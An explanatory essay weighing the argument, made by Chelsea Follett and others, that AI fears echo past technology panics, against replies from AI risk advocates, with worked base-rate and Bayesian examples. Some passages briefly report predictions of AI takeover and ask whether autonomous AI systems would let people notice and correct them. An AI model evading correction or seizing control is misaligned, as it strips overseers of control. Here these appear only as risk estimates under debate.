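# Replies from AI Risk Advocates to Chelsea Follett's Comparison of AI Fears with Past Technology Panics

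## What Follett and others argue from past technology panics

A technology panic is widespread alarm about a new technology that later looks out of proportion to the harm the technology did. Newspapers and officials of the past two centuries left a long record of such alarms, including ones over bicycles, telephones, radio, cars and video games. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several writers have made the argument from past panics, which uses that record to conclude that fears of artificial intelligence are probably exaggerated too. One of them is Chelsea Follett, who writes about the history of living standards.

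Many fears of AI concern jobs, schoolwork or art. But AI risk advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and that this calls for action now. In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Writers who call the fear of AI a panic often do not say whether they mean worries about homework or about extinction.

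Three terms recur in this dispute. Sociologists use "moral panic" for a wave of public fear that treats some group or thing as a threat to society's values and exaggerates the actual danger. A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to judge how a similar new case is likely to turn out. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. In a hypothetical example, a historian lists fifty inventions that drew warnings of grave harm and finds that the harm occurred in two cases. The base rate is 4 percent, and a person who puts AI in that class would start from 4 percent, then adjust up or down for AI's distinctive features. Writers who argue from past panics mostly cite striking examples and do not count cases.

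### Follett and Human Progress

Follett is managing editor of Human Progress, which publishes data on long-run improvements in human well-being. It is a project of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Her books are *Centers of Progress*, on forty innovative cities, and *The Grim Old Days*, on pre-industrial life, which she said would come out in October 2026. She writes mainly about how bad the past was, and she approaches AI from that perspective.

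Follett made this comparison in *Progress is the Exception, Not the Rule*, a 2026 episode of the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy's podcast. When O'Shaughnessy asked her about the biggest obstacle now facing people who argue for innovation, she answered, "I think right now the big battle is probably fear of AI." She said similar pushback had occurred throughout history, and attributed it to psychological biases against change and to resistance from people who stand to lose from a new technology, even where the public gains. Uber and Lyft, for example, once had to get past rules that protected taxi firms, but she said ride-hailing companies now want rules to hold back self-driving cars, which she expects to save many lives. She also granted that innovation destroys as well as creates, and that someone usually loses.

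Follett treats the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s, when many people expected mass starvation, more carefully than the word "panic" suggests. She told O'Shaughnessy that the worry was "somewhat understandable", since the world's population was growing at an unprecedented pace. She said the famine did not come because parents had fewer children once they could expect them to survive, and because the Green Revolution enormously increased farm yields. This argument is stronger than a list of failed prophecies because it gives causes that a reader can check. She offered no comparable argument about AI. She discussed incumbent businesses, self-driving cars and online nostalgia, but not the possibility that AI systems might themselves act against people.

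No AI risk advocate appears to have answered Follett by name. Advocates such as the blogger Scott Alexander have instead replied to the argument she shares with others.

Much of the historical material behind that argument appears in *Pessimism in historical perspective*, an article from her project, Human Progress. The article draws on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old press clippings about feared inventions. The clippings range from doubts about gas lighting in 1809 and anesthesia in 1839 to a 1999 warning that e-commerce "threatens to destroy more than it could ever create". One writer said that horses would outlast the "automobile terror". Another complained in 1914 that wireless telephones would only ever benefit the privileged. In the 1930s people feared that radio would harm democracy and ruin childhood.

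These complaints vary widely in quality. A 1918 article lamented that cars were destroying the livery stable business and ending romantic carriage rides. It was right about both, but the weight its writer gave to the loss now looks foolish. The prediction about wireless telephones was wrong, since people now carry them in their pockets.

According to the article, the most remarkable thing is how often pessimists got the state to act. By 1936 a number of American cities had banned car radios on the grounds that they distracted drivers and might drown out fire engine sirens. Elevators, bicycles, cars, video games, headphones and hoverboards have all been banned or partly banned somewhere. The best-known case is Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865. According to a podcast transcript on the Human Progress site, it required every self-propelled vehicle to have at least three people in attendance.

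The article draws the modest conclusion that looking back at how people fought progress "helps put current technological and scientific debates in perspective". It does not mention AI. Others at Human Progress have connected past panics to AI, including Saul Zimet in a 2026 newsletter column. The project's *Pessimists Archive* page also carries a post whose subtitle calls banning smartphones, social media and "AI Like ChatGPT" stupid.

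### Why the alarms keep coming back

A series of false alarms could be coincidence. The argument from past panics is stronger if something causes alarm whether or not there is danger, and people who make it have proposed several such causes.

One explanation is that people are drawn to bad news. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has written on technology panics for years, drew on the journalist Dan Gardner in the Technology Liberation Front's *Muddling Through* (2014). Gardner holds that predictions of doom feel right because they match an intuitive pessimism. He adds that people prefer certainty to doubt, even certainty of disaster, so someone who confidently predicts ruin easily wins an audience. In Follett's view, people lose sight of problems once they are solved. She argues that those who have never met anyone with polio do not know what vaccines spared them, and that they compare the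 present with a past that never existed.

Money is another motive for opposing new technology. Jason Feifer, who hosted the Pessimists Archive podcast, recalled in the Washington Post how the American dairy industry vilified margarine when it arrived in the 1870s as a cheap rival to butter. Feifer (2018) grouped newspaper publishers' complaints about the internet with the dairy industry's attacks. Louis Anslow, the archive's founder, similarly describes how telephone companies sought a ban on cheap long-distance calls over the internet in the 1990s.

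Self-interest can also shape what people say in favor of a technology. In Georgia Tech's *Fears, Promises, and Emerging Tech* (2024), Calhoun, who studies the history of telegraph and telephone wires, reports that disputes over the wires resembled the current one over AI in both their promises and their fears. What people said about the wires often depended on what they stood to gain or lose. If a taxi firm's interest is a reason to discount its warnings about self-driving cars, an investor's interest is also a reason to discount the investor's assurances that the cars are safe.

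The psychologist Amy Orben describes a recurring cycle in her 2020 paper, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. She writes mainly about children and young people, and about novels, radio and smartphones. In her account, a new technology spreads, the public worries, and politicians turn to scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start afresh instead of building on earlier research. By the time good evidence arrives, a newer technology has taken over the public's attention, and the cycle begins again. Unlike Follett, Orben objects to the cycle partly because it delays policies that would make technologies serve people well. Her work supports the idea that panics recur, but not that governments should do less.

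### From the record to AI

The Pessimists Archive has helped make these episodes familiar. Its podcast covered claims that the telephone degraded social life, the bicycle caused various illnesses, and the novel corrupted the young. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) reports that the psychologist Steven Pinker, who sits on the Human Progress advisory board, called the podcast "invaluable" for putting present moral panics about technology in historical perspective. In an article about AI, Anslow recalls that officials once treated Mac computers as a threat to national security, and asks whether today's AI rules will look equally dated.

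Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies and another admirer of the archive, gave the argument its most widely read form in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that every technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and that AI is doing so now. He conceded that some technologies have had bad results and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about, but objected that panic inflates reasonable concerns and makes serious discussion harder. He also argued that some campaigners for regulation stand to profit from it, including AI companies that would like the law to keep out competitors. Apart from the history, he argued that AI is code that people write and run, that it has no wants of its own, and that people who think it might decide to kill humanity therefore misunderstand what kind of thing it is.

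Grady and Castro (2023) drew policy advice from the comparison in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a report from the Center for Data Innovation. They describe a Tech Panic Cycle in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks, then fades as people get used to the technology and see its uses. They judged that fear of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) was still rising in 2023, and concluded that lawmakers should "hit pause" on any new rules aimed directly at it "until the hysteria dissipates". But a legislator in the middle of the cycle cannot tell a fear that will fade from one that will prove correct, since both are rising, and waiting to find out is safe only if any harm can be repaired afterwards.

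Writers were still regularly making this argument in late 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a Cato commentary, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide for what can often feel like unprecedented times". The title of Lind's (2026) UnHerd piece, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, applies the word "panic" to the fear of extinction. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, which leaves room to take some dangers seriously while rejecting the largest one. Anslow leaves similar room. In *The only AI fear to take seriously*, Stephen McBride introduces an interview with him by comparing the panic over AI to earlier ones over the Walkman, coffee and chess, but promises one AI fear that deserves serious consideration.

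The record of past panics and the explanations for them make a stronger case together than either does alone. If people panic about nearly every important invention, their panic is little help in identifying the dangerous ones. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 new technologies are gravely dangerous, and the public panics over 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 80 percent of the harmless ones. That produces 90 justified panics and 7,920 unjustified ones. A technology that people panic about therefore has about a 1.1 percent chance of being gravely dangerous, barely higher than the 1 percent chance for any new technology.

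The result depends heavily on the 80 percent figure. If harmless inventions set off the relevant kind of fear only 5 percent of the time, there would be 495 unjustified panics, and the chance of real danger would be about 15 percent. The estimate therefore depends on which fears count as the same kind, and whether a complaint about carriage rides should be counted with a warning of extinction. The calculation also considers only the fact that people are alarmed. Someone who has studied the particular reasons for expecting harm from AI has other evidence, and the public's habit of panicking does not make those reasons better or worse.

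### Three claims in one argument

Writers who argue from past panics tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- People tend to fear new technologies more than the technologies deserve.
- Fears of AI are therefore probably exaggerated.
- Regulation of AI should therefore wait.

The clippings support the claim that people tend to over-fear new technology, at least for the inventions the archive covers. To apply that claim to AI, a writer has to show that AI belongs in the same reference class as the bicycle and the car radio, and knowing the history does not settle that by itself. John Stuart Mill was already writing about an end to growth during the Industrial Revolution, according to a post on the history of technological anxiety at the LSE's blog site. The post presents such history as giving perspective on "whether this time is truly different", which leaves the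 question open.

People who accept the rest of the argument disagree most about regulation. Schlott (2026), in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, sees the danger in hasty legislation. Her Cato colleague Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, prefers answers that balance the risks "without shutting down innovation", which could allow a fair amount of regulation. *The Economist*, in its leader *Pessimism v progress*, recognizes the recurring pattern of worry but draws nearly the opposite lesson to Grady and Castro's. It calls public hostility to technology a necessary step in adopting it, because such hostility led to seat belts, catalytic converters and traffic rules. O'Shaughnessy made much the same point to Follett, saying that people did not ban fire but did invent fire escapes, alarms and fire departments.

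The record of past bans is also inconclusive. Human Progress stresses how often pessimists won bans, while Feifer holds that people always oppose innovation but rarely stop it. Both can be true if most bans only caused delay. Follett would count the road deaths that self-driving cars could have prevented as a harm of delay. Yet the same history suggests that a society that restricts a useful technology too early usually gets it eventually.

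*The Economist* and O'Shaughnessy also base their confidence on the premise that technology is only a tool. *The Economist*'s editorial says that "technology itself has no agency," and O'Shaughnessy holds that the operator determines whether a tool does good or harm. AI risk advocates would not dispute this about a bicycle, but they do dispute it about AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions with little human direction.

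## What a record of false alarms can and cannot show

Most writers who cite past panics only imply that fears about AI will prove wrong too, but the author of an essay that Human Progress republished from the Pessimists Archive in 2023 argues this explicitly. He or she compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass famine. The famines never came, and the author concludes that "history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich".

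The same essay also makes arguments about AI itself. Yudkowsky often compares fighting a superhuman AI to a child playing against a chess engine. The author objects that chess, unlike the real world, is a bounded game that a computer can practice millions of times. Ehrlich's mistake doesn't affect the strength of that objection. He was wrong about crop yields and birth rates, which is relevant to AI only if confident predictions of disaster fail so regularly that their subject hardly matters.

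A closer comparison is with the warner's own past. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews Yudkowsky's career and reports the impression that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology guided each stage of it. It openly aims to publicize the negative side of his record, so the selection is one-sided. Still, a forecaster's earlier mistakes are a fair reason to trust his judgment less, though they do not weaken an argument that others can check or have reached on their own.

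### Alexander's search for a sound version

After reading an online thread that cited old fears of coffee as reassurance about AI, Scott Alexander tried to work out what the argument from past panics could mean. He usually answers such examples by saying that people have also worried about things that did happen, and that AI might be more like those. He compares the reasoning to hearing that someone wrongly denied that halibut were fish, and concluding that AI must be a fish too.

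Alexander then considers more charitable readings. One is that most technologies turn out fine, but people make the same argument with global cooling and overpopulation, which are not technologies. Another is that the world has never ended, so predictions of its end have a terrible record. Alexander replies that the global cooling and overpopulation scares were about mass death, not extinction, and that mass death has happened often, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. These examples support his reply only weakly, because they show that disasters happened, not that people correctly predicted them, and hardly anyone forecast the Black Death. His better objection is that a record of failed doomsday prophecies would not explain why people also bring up past fears about coffee.

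Alexander found the same kind of argument on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had liked the story as a caution against calling superintelligence impossible. But it is also a single case of someone being wrong, so he asks what telling either story could accomplish.

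A record of false alarms might show that an opponent could be mistaken. That refutes only people who claim to be certain, and few do. Pointing to past false alarms doesn't make the current warning more likely to be false.

The coffee example might also remind listeners of marijuana, violent video games and many other scares, and so of how often people worry over nothing. Alexander answers with tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, which people worried about too little until many had been harmed. The reminder would be useful only if someone showed that needless panic is more common than neglect, and he doubts that anyone has done so or could. He has the same doubt about psychological explanations. People may be drawn to bad news, as Follett and others hold, but they also ignore problems that are frightening to think about or expensive to fix.

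His last reading treats coffee as one small piece of a larger case. A person who expects Russia to win its war in Ukraine can reasonably write an article about Russia's good tanks without claiming that tanks settle the matter. How far readers should adjust their views depends on how the writer chose tanks. A writer who searched a hundred aspects of war for a Russian advantage was bound to find one, so the tanks would be almost no evidence that Russia will win. They would be slight evidence if the writer had picked an aspect at random and found Russia ahead, as coffee would be if a historian had drawn it at random from all past worries.

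Alexander ends without an answer, and adds that even coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm. Rulers feared that coffeehouses would lead to revolution, and organizing in coffeehouses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

His mockery works best against people who offer a single anecdote. Grady and Castro make a real inductive argument, because they offer a long series of false alarms and a reason to expect it to continue. In *Memetic Judo #1*, another AI risk advocate concedes that reasoning from failed predictions of extinction is technically valid, though weak. The strength of such reasoning depends largely on the quality of the sample.

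### Histories that misled

The 2019 Quillette essay is a broader attack on learning from the record. It answers a question from the first episode of the Pessimists Archive podcast, "Why can't we trust our own history?", with the example of the 2008 financial crisis. Models of house prices made no allowance for a collapse because their data contained none. This is somewhat overstated, since American house prices had fallen in the 1930s, but many lenders did assume that a long period without a collapse meant one could not happen. The essay considers it even worse to apply data from one invention to another. For example, the success of the car is no guide to whether networked driverless cars will expose their passengers' data or create a security risk.

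The author suggests that someone could fill an "Optimists' Archive" with rosy predictions that failed. Leaded gasoline and Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, both sold very well. Some of the mocked pessimists also predicted correctly. The Luddites expected machines to replace their skilled craft with factory drudgery, and moralists expected the car to make casual sex easier. Both happened, and later generations mostly accepted them. Whether an old warning counts as a false alarm can therefore depend on values as well as facts.

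But the author also relies on the kind of evidence that the essay rejects. The author says skepticism is warranted because 90 percent of startups and 95 percent of new consumer products fail. A product that nobody buys disappoints its investors, which is different from harming the public. If history is irrelevant to new inventions, leaded gasoline is as irrelevant to AI as the bicycle is. A more defensible view is that an old case is informative to the extent that the new invention shares the features that made the old one turn out well or badly.

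Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take a more moderate position in *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that people often overreact, but point out that some Jews and Roma saw the signs in Germany in 1935 and left, while others dismissed the warnings as alarmist and died. They add that people sometimes overreact and underreact at once, as when countries preparing for the next war built huge battleships instead of the aircraft carriers they needed. They conclude that no simple rule can replace examining each case in detail.

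The AI risk advocates chose examples of warnings that proved correct, just as the Pessimists Archive chose clippings of warnings that look foolish now, so their examples don't make it any more likely that AI is dangerous. But one example shows why false alarms are hard to count. Chlorofluorocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes Freon, were destroying the ozone layer until governments banned them by treaty, and the layer then began to recover. When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the result can look the same as if the warning had been baseless. A warning was a false alarm only if people could have safely ignored it, and readers can seldom tell that from old newspapers.

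### How cases get into a collection

An archive of warnings that now look silly leaves out the warnings that proved correct, so it would look the same even if half of all past warnings had come true. Readers can learn from it that people sometimes panic over harmless things, and what those panics sound like, but not how often warnings are wrong.

Masley, who has spent much effort debunking claims about the water use and climate impact of individual chatbot prompts, started a public list of other fake catastrophes in November 2025. He includes only fears that a few guests at a party of educated adults would share. This makes the list more telling than a collection of fringe fears, because it shows well-informed people making mistakes. But he asked his readers to send in fakes, so the list cannot show what share of the catastrophes educated people fear are fake.

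One AI risk advocate, tired of comparisons with past fears of bicycles and electricity, proposed paying researchers up to $20,000 to compile a full dataset of predictions that a technology would bring catastrophe. The researchers would record whether the people giving each warning were also building the technology, and whether the warning could have survived scrutiny at the time. The advocate had asked around and found no such dataset. The results might not support the case for worrying about AI. One reader replied that the false panic most like the fear of AI was probably the fear in the early 2000s that tiny self-replicating machines would run out of control.

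Hansen and Tickner did something close to this for health and the environment in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation and checked each one against scientific reviews. They accepted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the fear and later science gave high confidence, meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk was absent. The totals for each verdict are as follows.

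| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion, acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
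| False positive | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu in 1976, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Four cases out of 88 is less than 5 percent, but that figure understates how many of the fears were baseless. The scare over the MMR vaccine was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it is excluded from the four only because no regulator acted on it. If all the unregulated alarms and unsettled cases proved groundless, the total would rise to 47, slightly more than half. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They list monosodium glutamate as a real risk, for example, though food regulators generally consider it safe.

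The more useful finding is that 28 of the cases, nearly a third, were real risks, even though critics of regulation had put them all forward as overreactions. An unchecked list of silly scares will therefore probably include some that were justified.

The count can't be used to estimate how often warnings in general come true, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of all warnings. Hansen and Tickner go beyond their evidence when they conclude that false positives are rare compared with dangers that governments missed. The agency's first volume of case studies covered only missed dangers. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of false positives and received none they thought suitable.

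One of the four false positives also shows how reasonable a false alarm can be. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–1919. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got shots before officials suspended the program over reports of a rare nerve disorder, but the epidemic never came. Ford's advisers trusted an unbroken record much as the house-price modelers did, but this record gave them reason for alarm. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists then knew. In a tally of outcomes, it would still count the same as the man's complaint about the end of carriage rides.

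Hansen and Tickner describe the harm in their four cases as mainly economic, apart from the deaths and injuries that followed the flu vaccinations. False alarms can do far more harm. The essay on Ehrlich and Yudkowsky links fears of overpopulation to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. A government that acts on every warning as a precaution may do serious harm.

### Disasters that leave no historians

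Selection affects the record of every kind of warning. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough to be observed. It matters specifically for warnings of extinction, because nobody would be left to write the history of a technology that killed everyone.

If a thousand planets each developed fifty powerful technologies, and every technology carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, about 364 planets would survive. If the technologies carried no such risk, all thousand would survive. In both cases, historians on any surviving planet would see the same record of fifty technologies and no extinctions. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow, and argued that it leads people to underestimate risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Philosophers disagree about how much follows from it. More planets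 have historians when technology is safe, so being alive to study the record may itself be evidence for the safer possibility.

Survivorship bias would not hide an invention that killed a tenth of humanity, and people would remember many of the near misses, as they do with nuclear weapons. If dangerous technologies tend to cause smaller disasters before larger ones, a lack of smaller disasters is evidence of safety. Survivorship bias also doesn't excuse failed warnings about anything short of extinction, such as Ehrlich's predictions of famine, because billions of people would have survived even if he had been right.

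### What an alarm is worth

If people panic over nearly every invention, their panic barely helps identify the dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of technologies are catastrophic, and that people panic over 95 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 technologies, 95 panics would be justified and 8,910 would be needless, so a panic should raise the estimated risk only from 1 percent to about 1.05 percent.

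On these numbers, Follett and the others are right to give alarm little weight, but alarm doesn't lower the estimated risk below 1 percent either. It would be evidence of safety only if people raised it more often over harmless technologies than over catastrophic ones. Someone might believe they do, because the worst products, such as cigarettes, arrived amid enthusiasm. Even if only 80 percent of catastrophic technologies caused alarm, though, the estimate would drop only to about 0.9 percent. Silence would be more reassuring, since with the original numbers, 5 of the 995 technologies that cause no alarm are catastrophic, or about 0.5 percent.

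The alarm might be accompanied by a specific finding about the technology, one that is 20 times more likely to turn up if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then multiplies the odds by 20, from 95 against 8,910 to 1,900 against 8,910. That is a probability of about 17.6 percent. Nearly all of the increase comes from the finding rather than the alarm.

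The result depends on the figure of 20. If the finding were only twice as likely under real danger, rather than 20 times, the probability would be about 2.1 percent. The probability would be about the same if the finding kept its full strength but only one technology in a thousand were catastrophic. The finding must also be separate from the alarm itself, because a worried expert and a newspaper quoting that expert count as only one piece of evidence.

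### Where to start, and what has to move the estimate

The 1 percent in this example was arbitrary. One way to base a starting figure on history is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance of an event from its record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Fifty technologies without a catastrophe give 1/52, or about 1.9 percent. The added 1 and 2 reflect complete ignorance about the rate before the first trial, and they keep the estimate above zero even when the event has never happened.

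Five hundred harmless technologies would bring the figure down to about 0.2 percent. But the rule treats each new technology as having the same chance of causing a catastrophe as the earlier ones. If only five of the fifty technologies resemble AI in the ways that matter, the estimate is 1/7, about 14 percent. If none do, it is 1/2, the value the rule gives when there is no data. Even a good record offers limited comfort over time, because the same reasoning that gives 1.9 percent for the next technology gives almost even odds of at least one catastrophe among the next fifty.

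A defender of the argument from past panics can accept all of this arithmetic and still hold that history justifies a low starting estimate of the risk. On this view, alarm alone is no reason to raise the estimate, so AI risk advocates have to make their case with specific evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this evidence is missing. They report that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book led them to expect plenty of evidence that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and that they did not find it. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer, but their demand for evidence is still fair.

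Alexander's own reasoning leads to the same demand, since he thinks direct evidence about a danger should outweigh any sample of old worries. The two sides disagree about whether such evidence exists and about what a low estimate of the risk would justify. A 1.9 percent chance of extinction would be low as a forecast, but far higher than the risk of failure engineers accept for a bridge or an airliner.

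The essay on Ehrlich and Yudkowsky makes a related complaint, borrowed from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich. Brand asked how many years must pass without the world ending before people admit that their reason for expecting the end was wrong. A forecaster who names neither a date nor a warning sign can never be shown to be wrong. Being unable to date a disaster does not make a forecaster wrong. Seismologists cannot date the next large earthquake either, but they can point to measurements of the fault.

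## Which past fears AI fears should be compared with

AI risk advocates also object that bicycles and car radios are the wrong technologies to compare with AI. In a 2023 post, one supporter of pausing AI development recalled being told "with a pitying smile" that everyone thinks this time is different. The author replied that "technology" includes hair clips, plows, glucose monitors, computer viruses and nuclear bombs, which are too different to have a common track record worth extrapolating. The author called treating them as one thing a "bucket error". People who celebrate the record of technology also tend to leave out weapons, although governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons and few people think the world is worse off as a result.

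One reader agreed with most of this but defended a weaker rule. The reader wrote that people can presume a new technology is good unless strong enough evidence shows otherwise, much as they presume lying is wrong without thinking it always is. That seems right, so the question is what sets AI apart from most inventions.

### What people feared

Most of the alarms in the Pessimists Archive concerned morals, health, jobs or manners. The people who wanted car radios banned did not expect them to cause human extinction, so the harmlessness of car radios is weak evidence about AI, which some of its own developers think could cause it.

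Skeptics have a better set of cases in Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), which traces popular predictions that technology would destroy civilization. He finds none before the First World War. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took no notice. After 1918 the fear was widespread. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, chiefly through attacks from the air. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7 percent of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. He then covers radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming, and ends with AI. He says people typically expect an apocalypse within twenty or thirty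 years, then lose interest without anyone having refuted the prediction.

People have several times expected other technologies to kill everyone, or come close to it, and civilization has survived. So it is not enough for advocates to say that nobody expected this of the bicycle.

Some of Landau-Taylor's cases are weaker than they look. Events proved Baldwin's prediction wrong, but the prediction of nuclear winter is untested because there has been no large nuclear war, and some climate scientists still defend it. Landau-Taylor also lists pollution among the failed prophecies, yet he reports that most wealthy countries mandated cleaner industry in the 1970s, which means that governments acted on the warning. He objects that people jump from showing that a catastrophe is possible to believing that it is near. He does not claim that the pattern refutes any particular fear, and he wants readers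 to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

The list of past fears is much longer if it includes religious prophecies. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Thelot finds the same plot in warnings about AI, with a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials and then either ruin or paradise, and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of old anxieties. But fitting this plot is poor evidence against a warning. Thelot's own outline gives an approaching asteroid as an example of the plot, and astronomers who spotted one would be right to warn people about it.

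### Who is warning

The dairy industry attacked margarine, a rival product, but many of the people warning about AI helped build the technology. Paul Christiano helped develop the now standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that he and his colleagues had spent their careers assuming that machines smarter than people would be a good thing. He now thinks nobody knows how to keep them under control.

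Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that a person trying to stop them would have as much success as one trying to stop the US military. He called the odds "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the next year alone nearer 10 percent than 1 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

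People who know a technology and profit from it are more credible critics of it than its competitors are. Still, experts have backed false alarms. Baldwin said he had heard distinguished air force men wish that nobody had ever learned to fly. Ehrlich, who raised a false alarm himself, was a biologist. Leo Szilard was right about the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but in 1950 he popularized the idea of a cobalt bomb whose fallout could kill everyone on Earth. According to Landau-Taylor, weather spreads fallout far too unevenly for that, and nobody ever built such a bomb.

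A warning's specificity is a better test than the credentials of the person giving it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that Szilard and Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt which materials would split and how the reaction would run away, rather than offering an intuition. Nielsen, who worked on AI and now worries about it, admits that nobody can do quite the same for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The difficulty is that if a human can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. That may well be true, but a forecaster without good grounds for worry could make the same argument.

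Nielsen also suspects that experts disagree partly because of their training. Physicists and chemists have a feel for how much hidden power matter contains, whereas economists tend to think about scarcity. If so, the number of worried experts depends a good deal on which profession someone asks.

A reader commenting on an AI column in the Human Progress newsletter questioned the motives of the movement against AI extinction, asking what it would do differently if it mainly wanted status, funding and influence. It would still predict catastrophe, call for global rules and found new institutes. The reader conceded that this does not prove bad faith. It is also weak evidence of bad faith, since sincere people who were right about the danger would do the same things. Christiano's interests are mixed. He heads a nonprofit that researches AI safety, which matters more if he is right. But he also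 wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, a pause that would slow down OpenAI.

The more serious problem is that the warnings are not independent. Landau-Taylor writes that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to start the leading AI companies. If the people who chose to build AI already believed it would be immensely powerful, their agreement with Yudkowsky adds less evidence than it appears to.

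### Whether there is a second try

Much of the good record of past technology comes from people fixing faults after they had caused harm. Cars, for example, killed people for decades while engineers and legislators worked out seat belts, safer roads and licensing. Nobody could repair extinction, and an AI takeover might be nearly as hard to undo. The line "It would be hard for humanity to recover" heads *Paul Christiano*, Christiano's interview with Patel (2026). A base rate drawn from technologies with fixable faults will therefore be too reassuring about AI.

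The fact that a harm would be irreversible does not make it more likely. Some people feared that particle accelerators would set off a disaster that destroyed the planet, which would have been as final as anything feared from AI. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon at higher energies than the accelerators produce for billions of years. Because the feared harm was irreversible, it was worth checking before anyone switched the machines on, and the check was reassuring. There is no comparable natural evidence for AI. People may learn enough from smaller accidents before a large one happens, but that depends partly on whether AI systems acting on their own would let people notice and correct them.

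### Weapons, pathogens, famine and grey goo

AI risk advocates prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. In both cases specialists described the danger in advance, most governments came to agree, and hardly anyone now calls the fear a panic. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. On pathogens, Nielsen cites an experiment in which researchers accidentally made mousepox, a mouse virus, far deadlier, and the worry that a similar change would make smallpox far deadlier to humans. He also cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that looked for weapons able to kill nearly everyone.

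Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens show that some technologies are dangerous enough to need strict control. But neither has destroyed civilization, so they don't establish a high base rate of catastrophe. They are a better argument for regulating AI than for predicting that it will kill everyone.

Skeptics can point to Ehrlich's mistaken warning about a population bomb, which other scientists also supported. But farmers and parents had years to adapt, and people would have far less time if Christiano is right that the danger from AI could arrive within months. The two cases would be more alike if AI improves more slowly than he expects.

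An even closer comparison is the early 2000s scare over "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying machines that would consume the living world. One advocacy group expected advanced nanotechnology within about ten years, warned of an arms race, and wanted a single international body to control its development. Some people who took the idea seriously, including Yudkowsky, later warned about AI in similar terms. The machines were never built because the physics and engineering proved much harder than their promoters had thought.

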